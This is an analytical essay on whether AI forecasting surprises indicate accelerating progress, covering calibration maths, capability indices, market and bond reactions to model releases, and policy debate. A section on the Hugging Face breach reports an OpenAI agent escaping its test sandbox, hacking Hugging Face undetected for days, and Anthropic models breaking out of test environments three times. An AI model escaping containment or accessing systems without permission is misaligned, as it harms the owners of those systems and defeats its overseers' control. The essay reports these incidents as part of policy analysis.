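The number of surprises might rise when a field moves faster, because the field reaches more milestones worth asking about. But it would rise just as much if a donor paid for more surveys. Dividing the number of surprises by the number of questions corrects for this, but if forecasters are calibrated, the resulting rate doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving.

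### Forecasters who expect a repeat of last year

Real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and a simple rule shows what their mistakes can reveal. Suppose people always expect AI to gain as many points this year as it gained last year, on a scale with no upper limit. Their error is

eₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

where gₜ is this year's gain and gₜ₋₁ is last year's. The table applies the rule to five imaginary fields for four years.

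| Field | Gain in the year before | Gains in the next four years | Average gain | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Steady and fast | 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accelerating | 15 | 20, 25, 30, 35 | 27.5 | +5, +5, +5, +5 |
| Slowing down | 35 | 30, 25, 20, 15 | 22.5 | −5, −5, −5, −5 |
| Irregular | 5 | 25, 5, 25, 5 | 15 | +20, −20, +20, −20 |

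Forecasts for the fastest field contain no errors. The slowing field falls short of expectations every year, although its average gain is 50% larger than the steady field's. Forecast errors are largest for the irregular field, which on average moves no faster than the steady one.

Adding up the errors shows why. Each year's gain appears once with a plus sign and once, in the following year's error, with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the last gain and the first:

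e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ = gₙ − g₀

In the accelerating field, the signed errors add up to 35 − 15 = 20, or 5 a year. Their average shows how much the yearly gain has changed, not how large it is. If people look only at the size of the errors, they measure a mixture of acceleration and irregularity. If they record only the positive errors, the irregular field appears to produce a breakthrough every other year.

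More sophisticated forecasters might notice that gains in the accelerating field are growing by 5 points a year and extrapolate that growth too. They will then make no errors in that field unless the acceleration changes. In the irregular field, extrapolating the latest change in gains doubles their errors from 20 points to 40. After gains of 5 and 25 points, they will predict a gain of 45, but the actual gain is 5.

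Forecasters may also take years to catch up with a single change. Suppose AI gained 6 points a year for a long time, then gains 14 points every year. If people move their expectation halfway towards the latest result each year, they will be 8 points too low in the first year, then 4, 2 and 1. One acceleration would therefore produce four forecasts in a row that were too low, the last of them three years after it happened. Todd's habit of setting forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one would have this effect.

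### What raises or lowers the count

The number of reported surprises depends on how many people are watching as well as how many questions there are. If 50 forecasters each have an independent 10% chance of finding an outcome surprising, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. Forecasters share information, so the true figure is lower, but a journalist looking for a surprised expert will usually find one.

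AI companies also influence the count by choosing when to release their models. If a company improves its best model by 12 points a year, monthly releases produce 12 new records and a yearly release produces one, even though the pace of progress is the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drew a straight line between consecutive records in some of its calculations so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

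Secrecy can hide surprises or postpone them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research takes place inside the leading companies. The public can't be surprised by a model until the company releases it, and then months of improvement appear at once. As a result, steady progress inside the company looks from outside like the irregular field in the table.

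A benchmark's maximum score limits how far results can exceed forecasts. If forecasters expect 98% on a benchmark, even a perfect score can't beat their forecast by more than two points. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, the best scores thought possible average about 1.82. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey predicted more than that, so their forecasts could not have been too low, however fast AI progressed.

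The recorded result also depends on which models people test. The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. If so, the median forecast of 1.1, which looks almost perfect, was too low.

A tally that leaves out negative surprises, as the Metaculus essay's mostly did, can't distinguish an accelerating field from an irregular one.

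### Whether a forecast should drift

Some people look at how forecasts change instead of counting outcomes. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way her estimate will move, so if experts keep raising their estimates, their forecasting may be at fault, even if AI seems to keep exceeding their expectations.

Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2040. If she already expected to say 40% next year, she would have reason to say 40% today. Her present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

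p₀ = E[p₁]

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the property to test whether AI agents use all the information they have. A simple version of the test compares each revision with the estimate before it. For a rational forecaster, the two should be unrelated. If high estimates tend to rise further, the forecaster is becoming entrenched in her opinion, and if they tend to fall back, she has been overreacting.

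Ana's estimate can still move a lot. Perhaps there is a one-third chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 50% and a two-thirds chance that the evidence will lower it to 20%. The weighted average is 30%, which matches her current estimate, as it should.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test of how much estimates should move. They measure movement by squaring each change in probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two must balance on average:

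expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

Ana's expected movement is ⅓ × 0.20² + ⅔ × 0.10² = 0.02. Her uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 today. Next year it will be 0.25 or 0.16, with an expected value of 0.19, so the expected reduction is also 0.02. If she made large revisions every year and still ended up near 50%, she would be revising her forecast more than her evidence justified.

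To apply the test, researchers take many series of forecasts, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement in each, and check whether the average difference is zero. As *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains, researchers don't need to know what process produces the evidence. The balance also holds between any two dates, so they don't have to wait for the questions to resolve. This could be useful for AI panels, since few of their questions have known answers.

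People often fail the test. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied it to a representative survey of what people expected to earn. Beliefs moved about five times as much as the reduction in uncertainty justified, and the researchers' simulations suggest that errors in the survey answers are unlikely to explain all of the excess. Still, random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each answer adds about 2σ² to the measured movement per revision. If the noise in Ana's answers has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it adds about 0.005 per revision, or a quarter of the movement that her evidence justified.

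Frequent revisions of AI forecasts could come from real news, overreaction or careless answers. A persistent drift in one direction is better evidence about the forecasters than about AI. If their probabilities for events by fixed dates rose year after year on many separate questions, they could have done better by raising them earlier. A single rise isn't enough to show this. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023 than in 2022, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, so the change may have been a reasonable response to news.

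### Why median dates slip

Median dates don't follow the martingale rule, so they can move later every year without anyone making a mistake, as the Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI mostly did.

Suppose a milestone has a 7% chance of arriving each year, and everyone knows this. The median arrival date is then always about nine and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year until the milestone arrives.

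The probability for a fixed date behaves differently. At the start, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 51.6%. A year later, there is a 7% chance that the milestone has arrived, which makes the probability 100%. Otherwise nine years are left, and the probability has fallen to 48.0%. The average of the two cases is

0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 48.0% = 51.6%

So the forecaster's probability was right on average, even though her median date slipped in every year but the last.

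The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when the yearly chance isn't constant. If a forecaster had put 10% of her probability on years that have now passed without the event, her new median is the date by which she originally gave the event a 55% chance of happening. Time passing without the event can only move a median later, so if her median moves earlier, she must have received some news or changed her reasoning.

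Expectations can change even when the forecast date doesn't. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. If researchers had believed in a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the date should have moved back by about six years, so they may have shifted modestly towards expecting HLMI sooner. The less likely they had thought HLMI was before 2022, the smaller this shift was. If they had thought it very unlikely, the date should hardly have moved anyway.

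### Measuring pace directly

Anyone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing can measure that without asking what people expected. Because individual benchmarks soon saturate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many of them into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same idea. It estimates a capability C for every model, along with a difficulty D and a steepness α for every benchmark. The expected score is then

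score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model two units more capable scores 88%, and one four units more capable scores 98%. At that point the benchmark barely separates good models from better ones, so harder benchmarks are needed to tell them apart. Easy and hard benchmarks can share a scale because some models have scores on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single scale mainly for simplicity, and one number can't show that a model has improved at mathematics but not at something else.

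Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it cautions that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, with data up to August 2026, it fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models and to earlier kinds of model. The slope was 14 points a year for the reasoning models, which appeared from September 2024, and 6 for the earlier ones. The change comes a few months later in the second analysis, but both analyses imply that the pace roughly doubled in 2024. Since then, the record for publicly released models has followed a nearly straight line.

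In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI examined the acceleration more closely on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and used each to predict the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and earlier models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine an exact rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. WeirdML also had only about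 a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes the subjects convenient for training AI. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index because it is measured in hours of human work. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. But METR can measure a long horizon only if it has enough tasks of that length, and timing skilled people on tasks that take days is slow and expensive. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can't tell whether its true horizon is, say, 20 hours or 200. Replacing the tasks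 with harder ones can also shift the trend, so part of an apparent change in pace may come from the change in tasks. The tasks also cover only software work.

One unusually good model can distort a short trend as well. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much faster they coded with AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Taken at face value, the gain over coding without AI rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the last survey followed Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend.

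Revenue measures how much customers will pay for AI rather than how well it does on tests. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

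In a hypothetical example, one company starts with revenue of $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $100 million and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Anyone who assumes the total will grow at the previous year's rate will underestimate it and be surprised every year, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

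### Progress inside one company

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt so far to measure the pace of AI progress from inside a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, until the end of October 2026, interviewing employees and examining scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

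The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

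Epoch AI's public scores show that one company can speed up while the overall record doesn't. Based on those scores, Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Some of that acceleration was catching up with OpenAI, since Anthropic was three points behind the record at the start of the second period and set the record at the end. Unreleased models account for another part of the difference. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

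### Pace and surprise since 2021

If surprises tracked the pace of progress, forecasters should have made their largest errors when AI was improving fastest. In this table, the ECI gains for 2025 and 2026 are differences between record scores.

| Period | Pace on the ECI | How benchmark forecasts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | about 8 points a year (very uncertain) | far too low on MATH and MMLU |
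| 2025 | 12 points in the year | mostly close, with errors in both directions |
| First half of 2026 | 7 points, or about 15 a year | too low again on several questions |

AI improved faster in 2025 than in 2021 and 2022, but forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. In 2026, forecasters again underestimated progress, although the index had risen only slightly faster than in 2025. Each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the difference in speed may not be real.

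Different people made the forecasts in each period, which probably explains much of the pattern. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 had little experience with language models. Planned Obsolescence concludes that most experts were surprised by progress in language models in 2022 and 2023. AI Digest's respondents in 2025 followed AI closely and expected fast progress. LEAP's members in 2026 were a broader group. Progress had already exceeded many of their forecasts before the deadline, but forecasts that were too high couldn't be identified until the deadline passed.

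The shape of benchmark curves may explain some of the 2026 misses. The best FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 on the log-odds scale in 2025 and by 3.1 in about the first nine months of 2026. Progress in 2026 was therefore only somewhat faster on that scale, though it was nearly twice as fast in percentage points.

### When surprises are evidence of acceleration

Surprises can still show that AI has sped up, if someone collects them properly. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has recently accelerated. She takes 20 independent questions with fresh, calibrated forecasts. If the pace is as expected, each result has a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast's 95th percentile. If progress has accelerated, she thinks that chance rises to 20%.

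Five of the 20 results turn out to be that high. This is more likely under acceleration by a factor of

(0.20/0.05)⁵ × (0.80/0.95)¹⁵ ≈ 78

Her odds of acceleration rise from 1 to 4 to about 19 to 1, or 95%. That is a large change from five surprises.

The calculation fails if the questions aren't independent. Suppose all 20 benchmarks measure nearly the same ability, so that one excellent model determines the results on all of them. Ana then effectively has one question with one surprising answer. The factor drops from 78 to 4, and her probability rises only to 50%.

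Ana also has to look at the surprisingly low results, because the high ones alone can't show whether progress has sped up or only become irregular. If irregular progress gives each question a 20% chance of a very high result and a 20% chance of a very low one, and acceleration makes very low results almost impossible, then five high results and no low ones would be about 75 times more likely under acceleration. If there were five high and five low results, acceleration would be a poor explanation.

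Forecasts must be recent because old ones can keep producing surprises long after a single change in pace. A forecast from 2022 may be far too low in 2026 because AI sped up in 2024, even if the pace has been constant since. Even with recent forecasts, Ana's test detects acceleration rather than speed, so a field that goes from very slow to slow would pass it, while one that has advanced at the same rapid pace for ten years would not.

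The XPT's four AI results, most of which surprised the superforecasters, don't meet these conditions. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, and the forecasts date from 2022. AI progress may have sped up after that, as the ECI indicates, or the superforecasters may have expected too little progress from the start. We can't tell which from their errors.

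## Do surprising advances have larger social effects?

How much an advance changes society depends on how many people use it, what it costs, who makes or loses money, and whether governments change their rules because of it, as well as on how unlikely forecasters thought it was. A surprising advance can therefore have a smaller effect than an expected one.

### Four combinations of surprise and effect

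AlphaStar's win at StarCraft in 2019 came sooner than Metaculus users expected, but it changed little for anyone outside the game and AI research. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores during 2025, which forecasters had predicted almost exactly, also had little visible effect on most people's lives.

ChatGPT had a much larger effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write that its release in November 2022 marked a substantial increase in public attention to AI. Technically it was a modest step, a chat version of GPT-3.5, which resembled language models that developers could already use. The bigger surprise was its popularity, though this is only an impression unless somebody had forecast that popularity beforehand. The technology also surprised many researchers, according to their answers to AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

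Expected advances can also have large effects. Branch (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that researchers had warned for years that AI systems might find security flaws and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents.

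| Advance | Whom it surprised | Who expected something like it | Effect outside AI research so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft win, 2019 | Metaculus users | – | Small |
| FrontierMath record, 2025 | – | Respondents to AI Digest's survey | Small |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | The public and many AI researchers | Some specialists in language models | Large |
| R1, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025 | Investors | The head of Anthropic, by his own account | Large but brief in share prices |
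| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Many officials | Researchers in AI and cybersecurity | Inquiries, bills and a lawsuit |

These cases show that surprising advances don't always have large effects and that unsurprising ones sometimes do, but not how often. People mostly remember advances that were surprising or had large effects, which distorts the comparison. Suppose that out of 100 advances, 20 are surprising and 10 have large effects, with no connection between the two, so two of the surprising advances have large effects. If newspapers cover only the 28 advances that are surprising, have large effects or both, then all eight of the unsurprising advances they cover have large effects, compared with two of the 20 surprising ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that surprising advances are less likely to have large effects.

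Someone who judges surprise afterwards can make the opposite mistake of assuming that an advance with large effects must have been surprising. A fair test would use forecasting questions written in advance and track the effects of every outcome for years, including the unremarkable ones.

### What share prices measure

Share prices react to AI news within days, which makes them a tempting measure of its effect. However, they react only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. If an advance would add an amount V to a company's value, and investors give it a probability p, the share price already includes p × V. When the advance happens, the company's value rises by the rest:

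change in value = (1 − p) × V

Suppose an advance is worth $100 billion to a chipmaker. If investors had given it a 90% chance, the company's market value rises by $10 billion when the advance happens. If they had given it a 10% chance, the value rises by $90 billion. The advance is worth the same in both cases, but judging by the rise in market value makes the surprising one seem nine times as important.

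The best-known market reaction to an AI model followed DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes the model as roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, with an estimate of about $5.6 million for R1's base model (excluding earlier research and experiments), compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. Most of the evidence for these low costs came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned it.

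Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% on Monday 27 January. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that this cut the company's value by $592.7 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Investors reasoned that if developers could train a leading model so cheaply, they would need far fewer chips than Nvidia's share price implied. Closing prices in Taboga's comparison show that Amazon ended the day 0.2% higher and Meta 1.9% higher, although Fortune (2025) wrote that both tumbled along with Alphabet and Microsoft. The losses therefore fell mainly on companies that supply computing power.

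*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that R1 drew immediate attention among machine-learning specialists, while the wider public reaction peaked a week after its release, on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he had expected such a model. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes him calling DeepSeek-V3, the company's previous model, "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei later told ChinaTalk that the strongest reactions came from people who hadn't been following the technology closely. He had reasons to play down a competitor, and he said this after the release, so it isn't a recorded forecast. Still, the one-week delay fits his account that specialists and investors had different information.

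The sell-off was also a poor predictor of R1's effects. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months. People used open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) much more, but they also used closed models more. Cheaper AI seems to have increased total use. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, estimates that around the release, US firms with high exposure to generative AI had already gained 1.2% relative to firms with low exposure.

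Moonshot AI released another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Like R1, it was close to the best models of its time, but it cost about half as much as OpenAI's leading model, a far smaller discount than R1's. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% around each release. Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6% around Kimi K3's release, while shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga suggests that investors saw R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs, and Kimi K3 as news about competition. He doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls, because both coincided with company earnings reports, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

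### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked for a broader effect by studying US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's profits. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. If investors expect AI to change living standards, they should value money paid in 10 or 20 years differently, so yields should move when investors learn something new about AI.

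The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Some of those dates are only days apart, so a regression has to separate their effects:

Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[t = τ + j] + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in yield on day t, τ runs over the release dates, and αⱼ is the typical change j trading days after a release (or before it, if j is negative). The bracketed term is 1 if day t is j trading days after release τ, and 0 otherwise. In the model, the change on a day three trading days after one release and ten before another is α₃ + α₋₁₀, plus an error εₜ for all other news. Adding up the α's gives the total change around a typical release. The researchers measured this total over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side.

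Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. For a ten-year bond with a single payment at the end, that raises the price by about 1%. To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the result was statistically significant for the shorter window (p = 0.039) but not the longer one (p = 0.132).

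They then sorted the releases by what Metaculus users seemed to learn from them. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group (p = 0.007 for the shorter window) and did not change significantly around the second (p = 0.976). This is the most direct evidence that good news about the pace of AI affects investors more than other AI news does.

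The second group may not have contained much bad news, though. Andrews and Farboodi measured each change over about six weeks, and a median date can slip by a few weeks in that time without any news. They also found signs that, on other Metaculus questions about AI, the releases in this group were good news on average, but less so than those in the first group.

The fall in bond yields is also puzzling. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or doubt they will be alive, so either belief should push yields up. In the researchers' simplest model, the typical release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Yields could also have fallen without investors becoming gloomier. AI's gains might go mostly to wealthy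 people who save a lot, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts doubt on the link between surprise and yields. He studied 47 models, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases, rose by about the same amount around the open ones, and barely moved overall. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He also points out that Andrews and Farboodi's original estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop when the average yield was about 4.25%.

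The two studies cover different periods and models, which may explain why they disagree. Evidence from share prices is also mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect on the S&P 500 or Nvidia, while *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that shares of the companies most exposed to AI did better than other shares around 29 major releases.

### Whether to prepare for a surprise

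Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that if advanced AI will have large effects, how surprising it will be also affects what people should do beforehand. If many people see human-level AI coming, somebody will probably do the most important preparatory tasks in the last years before it arrives. Anyone who does those tasks earlier only replaces a later worker, and has to guess what will be needed. Early workers should therefore choose valuable tasks that take a long time, such as building better institutions, shifting the direction of AI research, doing technical work that can't be divided among many people, or finding ways to get a clear warning sooner.

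If human-level AI comes as a surprise, only the few people who already expect it will prepare. They should then do the most urgent tasks themselves, such as developing tools to control moderately powerful AI systems.

A small calculation shows how the choice depends on her premises. Suppose Ana has time for one project. She could develop a safety tool worth 100 points, or build an institution worth 40, which nobody who starts late could finish. If people foresee advanced AI, there is a 90% chance that others will develop the tool anyway, so her work on it adds only 10 points on average. If they don't foresee it, that chance is 10%, and her work adds 90. When f is the probability that people will foresee advanced AI, the expected value of working on the tool is

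10f + 90(1 − f) = 90 − 80f

This equals 40 when f is 62.5%. Ana should build the institution if she thinks foresight is more likely than that, and develop the tool if she thinks it is less likely.

So far the example assumes that people who foresee advanced AI also act. If they act only half the time, the chance that others develop the tool falls from 90% to 45%, and Ana's work on it adds 55 percentage points even if everybody sees advanced AI coming. She should then develop the tool whatever f is. If people often fail to act on a warning, Grace's advice for an unforeseen arrival can also be right for a foreseen one.

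There is some evidence that warnings about AI have produced little action. In 2024, a bipartisan group of US senators published a report recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years on AI development and safeguards. Congress has done little to follow it up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Branch writes that policymakers often treated autonomous hacking by AI as a future concern, while AI companies argued that their existing tests and containment would be enough. He had a reason to stress earlier neglect because his article argues for a congressional investigation, but AP's account of the 2024 report is consistent with his.

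Different groups also get warnings at different times, as they did with R1, but Grace treats foresight as something the world either has or lacks. The group that expects very capable AI soon is no longer tiny, but its members disagree about what to do. Latecomers might also choose popular or profitable tasks over the most important ones, leaving the urgent ones undone however many people joined in.

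She didn't present the argument as conclusive, and one question she listed as worth studying was which kinds of evidence move people to act. She thought that less than a year of one person's work could substantially clarify several such questions, including how common sudden jumps are in other technologies. AI Impacts later studied that question for years.

### After the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face is a test of whether visible events produce more action than forecasts. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. An agent escaped, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Branch writes that it went undetected for days. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI said the activity came mainly from an internal research model it had not meant to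 release. Officials and outside forecasters could not have judged the risk from public models alone.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and politicians responded within weeks. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the breach when they introduced a bill that would require developers to build in a mechanism for shutting their models down quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte also cited the breach in arguing for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

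In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

At Hawley's subcommittee hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, a campaign group had sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without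 merit".

AI companies also reacted. OpenAI investigated the breach with Hugging Face and outside organisations and published a detailed report. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken out of test environments and gained access to other systems three times. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation and had reason to appear cooperative, so the request doesn't show how much its own views had changed.

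Some of the activity had begun before the breach. In June, an executive order had asked AI developers to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models before release. By early August, the Trump administration had reportedly finished a framework for testing them. Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, her AI oversight bill with Obernolte, after Anthropic's disclosure. AP also thought lawmakers were responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the leading companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

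The breach therefore seems to have sped up an existing debate. It drew more responses from Congress in ten weeks than the Senate's 2024 report had in two years, but they were mostly inquiries and proposals, and narrower attempts to regulate technology companies have failed before. The evidence for Grace's premise is mixed. A concrete incident got the attention of people who hadn't responded to earlier warnings, but attention is only the first step towards the work she had in mind. The breach also combined surprise with harm, so we can't tell which of the two made politicians respond.

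### Slow adoption by firms

Most economic effects of an advance come later, when businesses start to use the technology. The share of US firms that said they used AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question. AI's abilities improved much faster over roughly the same period. The best FrontierMath score, for example, more than doubled.

If adoption keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of US firms will use AI by early 2031. But adoption, like benchmark scores, often follows an S-shaped curve. If its log-odds keep rising at the recent rate, half of firms will use AI by late 2029. Under both projections, many firms will start using abilities several years after those abilities surprised researchers. The abilities will be familiar by then, so their largest economic effects may not be surprising.

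The share of firms is a rough measure. A company where one employee tries a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, and small firms far outnumber large ones. Firms that already use AI can also use much more of it. This helps to explain how AI companies' revenue in 2025 could grow far beyond what forecasters predicted while most firms still didn't use AI. (The same forecasters expected too much public concern about technology, so they didn't underestimate every social effect.)

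### How much growth people expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They gave each scenario a probability, then forecast how the US economy would do, both without assuming any scenario and under each one.

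The slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, resembles the one in LEAP's survey. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. Survey participants were told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

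On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. At least a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress 7% or less, so it would surprise them if a surprise is defined as an outcome they gave less than 10%.

The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. Growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025.

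| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

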